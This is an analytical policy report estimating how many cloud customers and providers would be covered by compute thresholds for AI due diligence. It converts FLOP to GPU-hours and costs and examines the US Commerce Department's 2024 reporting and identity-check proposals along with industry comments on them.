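# How many cloud customers would exceed compute thresholds for due diligence

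## What is being counted, and how compute converts into spending

Compute thresholds for cloud customers are proposed levels of computing use above which a cloud company would have to carry out due diligence, meaning closer checks on who a customer is and what the customer intends to do. Computation is usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Large AI models take so many of these steps that the thresholds run to 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and beyond. Training at that scale occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips and the buildings that house them are expensive, so many developers rent, either from large clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's or from smaller companies that specialise in AI chips. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service.

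Governments get much of their information about advanced AI from its developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud companies as an independent source of information, extending a know-your-customer scheme that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023. A cloud company already records which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, because it bills for them, and the customer can hardly falsify that record. It also serves several AI developers at once. The proposal follows the example of banks, which identify their customers, keep records and act on suspicious payments.

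Export control is a separate reason for due diligence on cloud customers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to certain foreign buyers, but as of July 2026 its export rules did not directly regulate renting the same chips through a cloud. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, the power to regulate these rentals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that would become useful if the rules were extended to cover them.

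Whether due diligence is workable depends on how many customers it covers. Banks' deepest checks can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client and its ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could borrow the practice because the relevant customers are few, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for fifty thousand accounts. Their answer to privacy concerns also assumes few customers. Laws such as Europe's GDPR protect individuals far more than companies, so a scheme confined to large corporate customers raises fewer difficulties than one that includes lone researchers. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has reached 95% accuracy in research settings, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. That rate would mean one mistake among 20 customers and a thousand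 among 20,000.

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They also concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. A threshold low enough to reach those uses would also cover a great many ordinary customers.

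### Five units that pass for one

The question "how many would this cover?" can refer to training runs, models, developers, cloud customers or compute providers. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model. A model is what a run produces, though developers abandon some runs without producing one. A developer is the organisation that makes models. A cloud customer is the legal entity that holds an account with a compute provider, and it may train no model, one or many. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power. Heim and colleagues extend this term to firms that run data centres for their own use, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by labelling its computing "internal".

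Take an invented firm, Larkfield, which owns one cluster (a group of linked chips that can work on a single job) and holds accounts with two clouds, North and South. Larkfield has released three models. It trained the largest on its own cluster, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The next took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Larkfield did the first half of that run at North and the second half at South. The smallest took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at North. Larkfield also spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP at South on a run that it gave up. Against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the counts come out like this:

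| Unit | Larkfield's total | Above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 4 | 2 |
| Models | 3 | 2 |
| Developers | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud customers, adding the two clouds' lists | 2 | 0 |
| Compute providers | 2, or 3 with Larkfield's own cluster | 0, or 1 with Larkfield's own cluster |

North sold Larkfield 9 × 10^24 FLOP and South sold it 8 × 10^24, so neither has a customer above the threshold, even though Larkfield rented 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues also propose that each cloud company track how fast a customer computes, since a developer who splits a large run between providers still needs a large cluster at each.

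The count can also be too high, because a customer's total use at a provider is only an upper bound on its largest training run there. Suppose Larkfield also runs a public chatbot on North's chips, which uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it appears on the same bill as training. Larkfield's total at North is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though North hasn't hosted a training run of that size.

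*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models at that scale. Some models had several developers and are counted under each of them. Dividing the number of models by a typical number per firm therefore gives an unreliable count of developers. It is of very little use for counting cloud customers, because a developer with its own data centre may not be one.

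### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Cloud companies do not bill in FLOP. They bill in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip rented for one hour. The conversion runs through a formula that Avellar and Grunewald give for auditors:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's top speed in operations per second, whereas FLOP is a total number of operations. Utilisation is the share of that top speed that the chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

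The H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022 and clouds still rent widely, is a convenient reference chip. *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, a table from the hardware reseller Exxact, lists its speed as 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours. The hours fall in proportion to the FLOP, to about 7 million for 10^25, 700,000 for 10^24 and 70,000 for 10^23.

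Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 30%, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 93 million GPU-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. If a provider sees only the GPU-hours and assumes 40% utilisation when the customer achieves 30%, it will overstate the customer's compute by a third. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that providers read utilisation from the chips where they can, and otherwise use a default assumption or infer it from power consumption.

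Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but this figure calls for caution because it disagrees with the arithmetic here. That many chips would provide 130 million GPU-hours, which the formula converts to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. By the same formula, 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 38,000 chips at 34% utilisation, or about 32,000 at 40%.

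### From GPU-hours to dollars

H100 rental prices vary by provider and by how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals at specialist AI clouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. Large clouds charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, gives $5.97 for H100s that customers of Amazon's cloud reserve and pay for in advance. The table converts GPU-hours to dollars at the $2.74 transaction price and at Amazon's $5.97 price, using unrounded hours.

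| Training compute | H100 GPU-hours | H100s running for 90 days | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 32 | $190,000 | $415,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 320 | $1.9 million | $4.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 3,200 | $19 million | $41 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 32,000 | $190 million | $415 million |

The first row of the table fits an older estimate by Rahman and colleagues, who put the cost of a 10^23 FLOP model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, based on cloud prices from December 2023 and utilisation of 30 to 50%. The sums cover only the chips for the run, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

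Prices vary more than these two columns show. Published on-demand prices in IntuitionLabs' comparison ran from $1.99 to $12.29 per H100-hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between about $140 million and $850 million. Prices also depend on contract length, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for terms from on-demand to five years. Estimates of compute from a customer's bill are therefore rough too. A customer who spends $10 million in a quarter at $2.74 per H100-hour gets 3.6 million hours, enough for 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the same spending at Amazon's price buys only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

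Switching to a newer chip changes the GPU-hours a run needs much more than it changes the cost. Exxact lists NVIDIA's B200 at 2,200 trillion FLOP/s in the same mode in which the H100 reaches 989 trillion, so at equal utilisation a run of 10^26 FLOP drops from 70 million GPU-hours to about 32 million. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, AWS's price list for reserved chips, gives August 2026 rates in the main US regions of $5.191 an hour for an H100 and $12.355 for a B200. At those rates the run costs about $360 million on H100s and $390 million on B200s. The B200 run costs slightly more because the chip's hourly price is about 2.4 times the H100's, while its speed on this measure is about 2.2 times as high.

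A chip's speed depends on the number format, because chips compute faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA lists a system of eight B200s at 72 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 9 × 10^15 per chip, which is four times the figure in Exxact's table. Two auditors could therefore start from the same bill for the same chips and reach totals that differ by a factor of four, unless the accounting rule specifies the number format as well as the chip.

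### The candidate thresholds

Some of the thresholds under discussion count the total number of computing operations (FLOP), while another measures the speed of a computing cluster. The European Union's AI Act and the guidelines under it use 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26 FLOP and set the separate threshold for cluster speed.

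| Threshold | Source | What it measures | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines; also the cut-off that Rahman and colleagues chose for their dataset | A model | 70,000 GPU-hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A model | 7 million GPU-hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2023 US executive order; California's SB 53 | A model | 70 million GPU-hours |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | 2023 US executive order | A cluster | 100,000 chips |
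| Y GPU-hours in a quarter | Avellar and Grunewald | A customer | Y has no value yet |

Only the last row measures a customer. The executive order came close, since it told cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model above 10^26 FLOP on their services, but its threshold still applied to the computation used to train one model. To apply such a rule, a cloud company has to work out which part of a customer's use went into each training run.

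The cluster threshold measures equipment, regardless of who uses it. A cluster at 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, would complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster a third of that size could do the same work in about three months, which supports Heim and colleagues' remark that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models.

Avellar and Grunewald propose the quarterly level to limit the scope of what they call compute provisioning audits. A cloud company would compile its allocation logs and billing records, apply the formula to each customer, and check the sum of that customer's jobs against the hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor. They have in mind a rule that does not yet exist, under which foreign clouds could buy American chips only if they capped the compute they provide to certain customers.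 Because they consider the audits relatively invasive, they would limit them to customers who exceed Y GPU-hours in a quarter and are in countries with a high risk of restricted uses. They also suggest a similar quarterly cut-off for a lighter check, in which an auditor compares a customer's declared purpose with its line of business.

The workload depends almost entirely on the choice of Y. Four servers with eight H100s each, running continuously for a quarter, use about 70,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $190,000 at the October transaction price, which is within reach of a start-up or a university department. Using seven million GPU-hours in a quarter takes about 3,200 chips running continuously. A developer whose run of 7 million GPU-hours falls evenly across two quarters would show only 3.5 million in each. A fixed threshold in GPU-hours also permits more computation as chips improve,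 since 7 million hours allow 10^25 FLOP on H100s but 2.2 × 10^25 on B200s. Avellar and Grunewald worry more about the opposite problem, that ever more customers will pass a fixed threshold as use grows, and they suggest reviewing the figure periodically or tying it to the amount of compute produced each year.

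## First estimates that only a few developers would be covered

Some of the earliest estimates of coverage were qualitative. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to carry out full due diligence on their largest AI customers. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They expected that level to capture only "a handful of models", and so inferred that the scheme would affect only a few customers of a few American providers. Other customers might face a brief identity check at most. They thought the numbers would be small enough for a government team to investigate some companies itself.

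Egan and Heim's argument relies mainly on cost. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so a firm above the threshold could afford the paperwork. An order of that size usually goes through a sales team, and chips were so scarce in 2023 that customers had to request them in advance, so the provider would know about the customer before training began. Egan and Heim did not count customers, but their conclusion is easy to believe for 2023. Heim and colleagues note that OpenAI worked with Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic with Amazon's and Google's. The two models that Egan and Heim name therefore came from two developers, with perhaps three cloud accounts between them.

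The number of providers was harder to estimate. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they consider enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these held AI chips, and Egan and Heim describe the exact number as unknown.

A cloud company could easily have more customers above the threshold than there are models above it. Egan and Heim want providers to track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They add in a footnote that developers refine a model as they go, so total compute use may be two to four times what the training itself takes. A developer whose largest run took only 2.5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The accounting period also matters, because if the total never reset, a customer renting 320 H100s continuously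 would pass 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years.

Egan and Heim predicted a bimodal distribution, with most customers either far below the threshold or well above it, because AI projects differ in compute by orders of magnitude and few firms work at the top. That may well have been true in 2023, but they offer no usage records to support it. A wide spread also doesn't imply a gap in the middle, since company revenues span many orders of magnitude too and there are firms of every size in between.

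Egan and Heim warned that the handful of covered developers would grow. Training compute was doubling every six to twelve months, so more developers who train in the cloud would pass a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level. At that rate, the largest training runs in December 2026 would use roughly 9 to 80 times as much compute as those in October 2023. Egan and Heim therefore wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. A review could raise the threshold, but it could also lower it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Lowering it might bring more customers under the rules.

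### Few by definition

Heim and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, writing that customers able to train frontier models "will by definition be few in number". They use the UK government's definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Only a few developers can be that close to the front at any one time, so the claim almost has to be true. But a cloud company needs a number of FLOP that it can compare with a customer's bill. If that number is fixed, the definition no longer guarantees that few customers will exceed it once the largest training runs are well above it.

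The table counts the developers at or above a fixed threshold in an invented industry. In 2023, the leading developer's largest run is exactly at the threshold. Each step down from there halves the run size, and every developer's largest run grows at the same rate. A sparse version of the industry has one developer at each step. In a crowded version, each step has twice as many developers as the step above.

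| Industry | Compute doubles every | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 12 months | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sparse | 6 months | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Crowded | 12 months | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Crowded | 6 months | 1 | 7 | 31 | 127 |

If the threshold rose with the largest run, every count in the table would be 1. With a fixed threshold, the count for 2026 depends on how fast compute grows and even more on how many developers are close behind the leader. Egan and Heim had a measured growth rate, but their only basis for the spacing between developers was their expectation of a bimodal distribution.

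Cost still limits how many customers would exceed the highest thresholds, since few can spend the roughly $190 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs on H100s. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much, so cost is a much weaker reason to expect few customers at that threshold.

### The Commerce Department's range of zero to 15

In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce put a number on coverage, for a proposed rule about developers and the owners of large clusters. (A separate proposal, from January 2024, dealt with cloud companies' foreign customers.) BIS, which is part of the department, drafted the rule to carry out the 2023 executive order on AI. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Under the text that the Federal Register (2024) printed, any US company, organisation or individual would have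 to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conduct an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 300 gigabits per second

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out that the executive order had set the networking figure at 100 gigabits. The draft's higher figure therefore excluded some clusters with slower links. BIS also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which could extend the rule to clusters spread over several sites.

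The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed and about 50,000 at its 8-bit speed, which is twice as fast. BIS's draft counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and excluded sparsity, a shortcut that doubles a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros. But it did not specify a number format, so the owner of a cluster of 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was either above or below the threshold.

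The two triggers would not always apply to the same firms. A developer could pass 10^26 FLOP in three months on about 32,000 rented H100s, but the cloud company that owned them would not have to report if it had no larger cluster.

Companies would report quarterly. After each notification, BIS would send detailed questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and safety testing, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. A single training run could therefore keep a company filing for two years, and more companies could file in a given quarter than were active above the thresholds at the time.

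The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already issued a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the draft rule, describes a survey from earlier that year as a pilot. BIS did not say in the notice how many companies it had surveyed or what they had answered.

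In the notice's analysis of small businesses, BIS assessed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It reasoned that small entities do not usually have access to so much computing power. It also reasoned that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing the April 2024 dataset by Rahman and colleagues.

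BIS's range starts at zero, which is odd because the agency had already surveyed the companies. The legal context probably explains this. BIS only had to certify that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, and an estimate of zero or 15 would have supported that equally well. The rule was also partly meant to find out how many American companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so, so BIS was estimating a number it hoped to learn from the reports.

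The claim about small entities seems right for most firms. BIS counted a business as small if its annual revenue was at most $47 million, about a quarter of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Start-ups may be an exception, because they can spend investors' money long before they have much revenue.

The range leaves out a group that might have been larger. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold, and BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey. Computing at that level costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the argument that only developers with vast resources would be covered no longer holds. The word "primarily" also makes the group hard to count. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by Encode Justice, a youth movement that supported the rule,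 compares a model trained on 60% biological data with one trained on 40%. If the second trains on twice as much data overall, it uses more biological data than the first but isn't subject to the lower threshold.

BIS expected the number of covered companies to rise as AI developed. Like Egan and Heim, it looked to later changes in the thresholds to limit the increase.

### Objections and the end of the rule

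Industry groups objected more to the estimated workload than to the estimated number of companies. BIS had estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents but gave no figure per company. Two technology trade associations, CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), divided the total by 15 companies and objected that the result, 333 hours each, was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also thought the burden was understated, but it wrongly called 333 hours the maximum per company. The average would be higher if fewer companies shared the total, reaching 1,000 hours each for five companies.

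None of the three groups disputed the range of zero to 15 or asked BIS to raise the thresholds. SIIA worried about the burden on emerging start-ups, but BIS's description of the covered companies seems to fit start-ups only if they have wealthy backers.

CCIA also found the definition of training unclear and asked BIS for a list of exempt activities. BIS had defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning, so a developer might have to add up the compute from several stages to know whether it had passed the 10^26 threshold. CCIA and SIIA both asked for a consistent way of measuring compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The choice of method could decide whether the rule applied to a developer near the threshold.

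The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raised the more basic objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less compute may perform better and be more dangerous. The think tank proposed thresholds based on performance instead. It also doubted that the rule could work for open-source models, which sometimes have many contributors and no clear owner.

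The objection about risk has merit, but a performance threshold would be of little use to a cloud company, which can add up a customer's chip-hours from billing records but cannot see how well the resulting model performs. Predicting how many customers it would cover would also be much harder. BIS said little in defence of compute as a measure. It had adopted the executive order's threshold for models and intended to update the technical conditions as the technology advanced.

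Some supporters wanted more frequent threshold updates or a broader rule. Encode Justice welcomed a rule that spared small entities and proposed revising the thresholds twice a year. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He asked for a registry of large chip clusters and for identity checks on domestic customers who use "substantial" cloud computing resources. The checks would have brought cloud customers into the scheme directly, but their number can't be estimated without a figure for "substantial".

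The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a collection of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order two months later, and no final rule appears to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly, which would have given it a basis that a new president could not simply revoke. Without a final rule, BIS had no quarterly reports to check its range of zero to 15 against.

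## The 2024 US cloud identity-check proposal and its count of providers

In January 2024, months before it proposed the reporting rule for developers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a much broader rule for cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. It set no minimum level of use and included free trials, so it would have covered a foreign student testing one small server as well as a company renting thousands of chips.

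The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021. It dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, steal data and move on before investigators can identify them. The second, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

Each provider would have had to write and run a customer identification programme. For each foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify every year that the programme was up to date. Providers with an approved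 scheme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption. American resellers would have had the same duties as the companies whose servers they sold, and a US provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if that reseller ran equivalent checks.

Separately, a provider would have to report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later "interpretive rules", so the proposal contained no FLOP figure, although the order behind it used 10^26.

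### From 25 providers to 1,837

BIS estimated a range for the number of affected providers. For the lower bound, it identified a core group of about 25 IaaS companies operating in the United States and assumed that they sold directly, with no domestic resellers.

For the upper bound, BIS added resellers. It had no data on how many American firms resell cloud services, so it added the Census Bureau's 2020 count of telecommunications resellers, 1,812, to the 25. BIS conceded that most of these firms would probably not be affected because they do not resell IaaS, but it used the figure anyway, reasoning that all of them could.

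A telecommunications reseller typically buys capacity on another company's phone or data network and resells it, so the upper bound is mostly a count of firms in a related industry. The true number of cloud resellers could still be higher, because a software consultancy or web host can resell cloud services without appearing in that census category.

Both ends of the range exclude foreign resellers. BIS wrote that it could not estimate their number because only the US providers have that information and they treat it as confidential. It assumed that roughly half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller, with a low value of 25% and a high value of 75%. The omission matters more for counting customers than for counting providers, because a US provider may record a foreign reseller as a single account, however many customers that reseller has.

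### Why the cost range is so wide

BIS put the cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a more than 600-fold range. It calculated both figures by splitting the work into seven tasks and, for each task, multiplying the number of providers by the share that would have to do it, the hours it would take and an hourly wage (full tables in Federal Register, 2024). The wages, $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, were double the average pay for each job to allow for benefits and overheads. BIS spread one-off costs over ten years.

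Dividing BIS's total annual cost for each task by the number of providers gives an average cost per provider, which separates the effect of the provider count from the other factors in the total.

| Task | Low case | High case | What BIS changed between the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $120 | $216 | Share of providers, from 50% to 90% |
| Writing the programme | $1,005 | $1,256 | Share of providers, from 80% to 100% |
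| Checking new customers | $3,115 | $38,940 | New accounts, from 100 to 1,000; share, from 80% to 100% |
| Updating the programme | $3,898 | $39,624 | Updates a year, from one to three; more hours for each; share, from 80% to 100% |
| Annual certification | $1,383 | $3,617 | Manager's hours, from 8 to 24; share, from 80% to 100% |
| Educating foreign resellers | $523 | $1,570 | Share of providers, from 25% to 75% |
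| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | $1,021 | $8,250 | Hours, from 28 to 80; share, from 25% to 75% |
| Total per provider | $11,065 | $93,473 | |

Multiplying these totals by each of the two provider counts gives four possible costs, of which BIS reported only the smallest and the largest.

| Number of providers | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $277,000 | $2.3 million |
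| 1,837 | $20.3 million | $171.7 million |

Going from 25 providers to 1,837 multiplies the cost by 73, and all the other assumptions together multiply it by 8.4. On a logarithmic scale, the provider count accounts for two-thirds of the spread. If BIS had known how many telecommunications resellers sell cloud services, most of the uncertainty would have gone. (The smallest figure is $277,000 here and $270,672 in BIS's headline because BIS took its low figure from a table with a 3% discount rate and its high figure from one with a 7% rate. The mismatch changes the range by about 2%.)

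Checking new customers and updating the programme together account for 87% of the rise in the cost per provider, and they contribute almost equally. In both the low and high cases, BIS expected revising the written programme to cost slightly more than checking the customers, so the rule's cost depends less on customer numbers than one might expect of an identity check. If each provider in the high case had 100 new accounts instead of 1,000, the rule would still cost $107 million.

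### A hundred new accounts, or a thousand

BIS came closest to counting customers with its figure of 100 to 1,000 new accounts per firm per year. In its table, BIS describes this as an estimate of the transactions "likely to be subject to CIP requirements" (customer identification programme) at each provider, but cites no data for it. BIS allowed 20 minutes for each check, at a cost of $39.

In the low case, 20 firms would run checks, because BIS assumed that a fifth of the 25 firms already had a programme in place. At 100 accounts each, they would check 2,000 new accounts a year. In the high case, 1,837 firms with 1,000 accounts each would check 1.84 million a year.

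These totals combine the assumptions oddly. BIS noted in the proposal that four large providers dominate the market. These four are presumably among the 25 core providers, yet the low case gives each core provider only 100 new foreign accounts a year. The high case gives every reseller 1,000, although about 99% of the telecommunications resellers have fewer than 500 employees. Assuming 1,000 accounts for each core provider and 100 for each reseller gives about 206,000 a year. Even 1,000 looks far too low for the largest clouds, since providers told BIS in 2021 comments that opening an account normally takes only an email address and a payment method.

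The account figures also leave out existing customers. Executive Order 13984 covers foreign persons who maintain accounts as well as those who open them, but BIS's tables include no cost for checking customers who already have accounts.

In a separate estimate of paperwork, BIS used the middle of its ranges. It took 929 providers as the number that would update and certify their programmes, which is simply halfway between 20 and 1,837. The average for starting up was 897. BIS arrived at these hours:

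- 245,229 to learn about the rule, write the programmes and check new customers
- 84,494 a year to update and certify the programmes
- 127,328 to educate foreign resellers and process reports

The midpoint of 550 accounts per provider gives about 511,000 accounts a year across 929 providers. This is not a best estimate, because the midpoint of 929 implies that about half of the telecommunications resellers sell cloud services, and BIS thought that most do not. The yearly hours are also lower than BIS's high case would suggest, because they allow for one update of each programme a year instead of three.

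These figures are not enough to estimate how many customers would exceed a compute threshold. That would require knowing how use is distributed across accounts, which BIS had no reason to estimate for a rule that covered everyone.

### Five hundred notifications

BIS also estimated that the rule would cost the government $409,200, assuming 500 notifications, two staff members reviewing each one for an average of 10 hours, and pay of $102.30 an hour. But those figures multiply to $1,023,000. The official PDF in the Federal Register has the same figures and the same total, so the discrepancy is in the proposal as published.

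At $102.30 an hour, $409,200 pays for 4,000 hours, or about two full-time staff, but the printed factors come to 10,000 hours, or about five staff. BIS may have revised one of the factors and forgotten to update the result. The total would be correct if two people spent four hours on each of 500 notifications, or ten hours on each of 200. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and similar companies, took the estimate to be two full-time employees and expected the real need to be far greater.

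BIS did not explain what the 500 notifications were. There are too few for them to be the annual certifications of all 929 providers in the midpoint estimate. If they were reports on foreign customers training large AI models, 500 would be an official guess at something close to the number of customers above a threshold, but nothing in the proposal supports that reading. BIS expected each such report to take a provider about 20 minutes but did not estimate how many there would be. Its cost tables combined the AI reports with the paperwork from foreign resellers, and it based the share of providers doing this work on how many had a foreign reseller, even though a provider with no resellers could still rent chips to a foreign AI developer.

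### What industry said about the numbers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave the most detailed criticism of the estimates, calling the lower bound of 25 providers implausibly small for a rule with such a broad definition. The proposal covered any service that gives customers computing resources on which they can run "software that is not predefined". BIS had said that this definition included proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. The coalition argued that, read broadly, it could also include blog hosts and virtual private networks (VPNs).

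The coalition also thought that BIS had used the wrong census category. It preferred the one for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021. This category is closer to the cloud business than telecommunications resellers, but its count is also an upper limit, because it includes firms that process data for clients but rent out no servers. With 17,000 providers, BIS's own costs per provider would add up to between $188 million and $1.6 billion a year. Better census data would only partly settle whether the right number is nearer 25 or 17,000, because that depends largely on which services the rule covers, which was for BIS to decide.

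The coalition argued that BIS's estimate of the number of accounts was too low by many orders of magnitude. It pointed to nearly 200 million live websites, each of which might need a hosting account, and to billions of VPN users. These numbers are no better than BIS's as a count of customers, because they cover all providers worldwide and include sites that have existed for years, and one customer can own hundreds of sites. The coalition's members know how many foreign accounts they open each year, but the coalition gave no such figure in its discussion of costs.

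*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, since a foreigner could otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American. The coalition agreed, and added that fines of up to $250,000 per violation would make providers more cautious. If ITIF and the coalition are right, the number of checks depends on all new accounts, not just foreign ones, and BIS's figures would be too low even if its count of foreign customers were accurate.

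BIS's estimate of the time per check also drew objections. ITIF expected staff to verify documents by hand, remotely and in many languages, because few countries have electronic identity systems that a provider could use. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Each customer review cost the banks $500 to $4,500, or 13 to 115 times BIS's $39. Reviews took 31 to 210 days, though that is presumably total elapsed time, not hours worked. Nearly all the banks had at least 500 people on this work, and most handled 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. A team of 500 doing 4,000 reviews a month would spend about 20 staff-hours on each, which is 60 times BIS's estimate.

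Bank reviews are a better guide to closer due diligence on a large corporate customer, where ownership may be complicated and the sums are large, than to the cost of checking a student's free trial. At $500 per check, the 1.84 million accounts in BIS's high case would cost $919 million a year, while a thousand customers above a compute threshold would cost half a million dollars.

The coalition had a stronger case on start-up costs. BIS allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, for a provider to write its programme, and included nothing for software. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, because existing sign-up systems collect payment details and cannot check identity documents. This estimate comes from a single company with an interest in a high number, but a provider that has to collect and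 store passports would certainly need more than a written policy.

Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the programme would be prohibitively expensive for small providers and new entrants, but did not offer his own count of providers. He proposed tiers based on a provider's size, products and risk, with firms sorted by census industry codes. He also wanted to limit the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allies and major trading partners. Either limit could sharply cut the number of covered accounts, because the draft rule treated a customer in Canada the same as one in North Korea. *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, an overview by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that some commenters wanted BIS to drop the disclosure requirements altogether, while others asked for a narrower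 range of products and providers.

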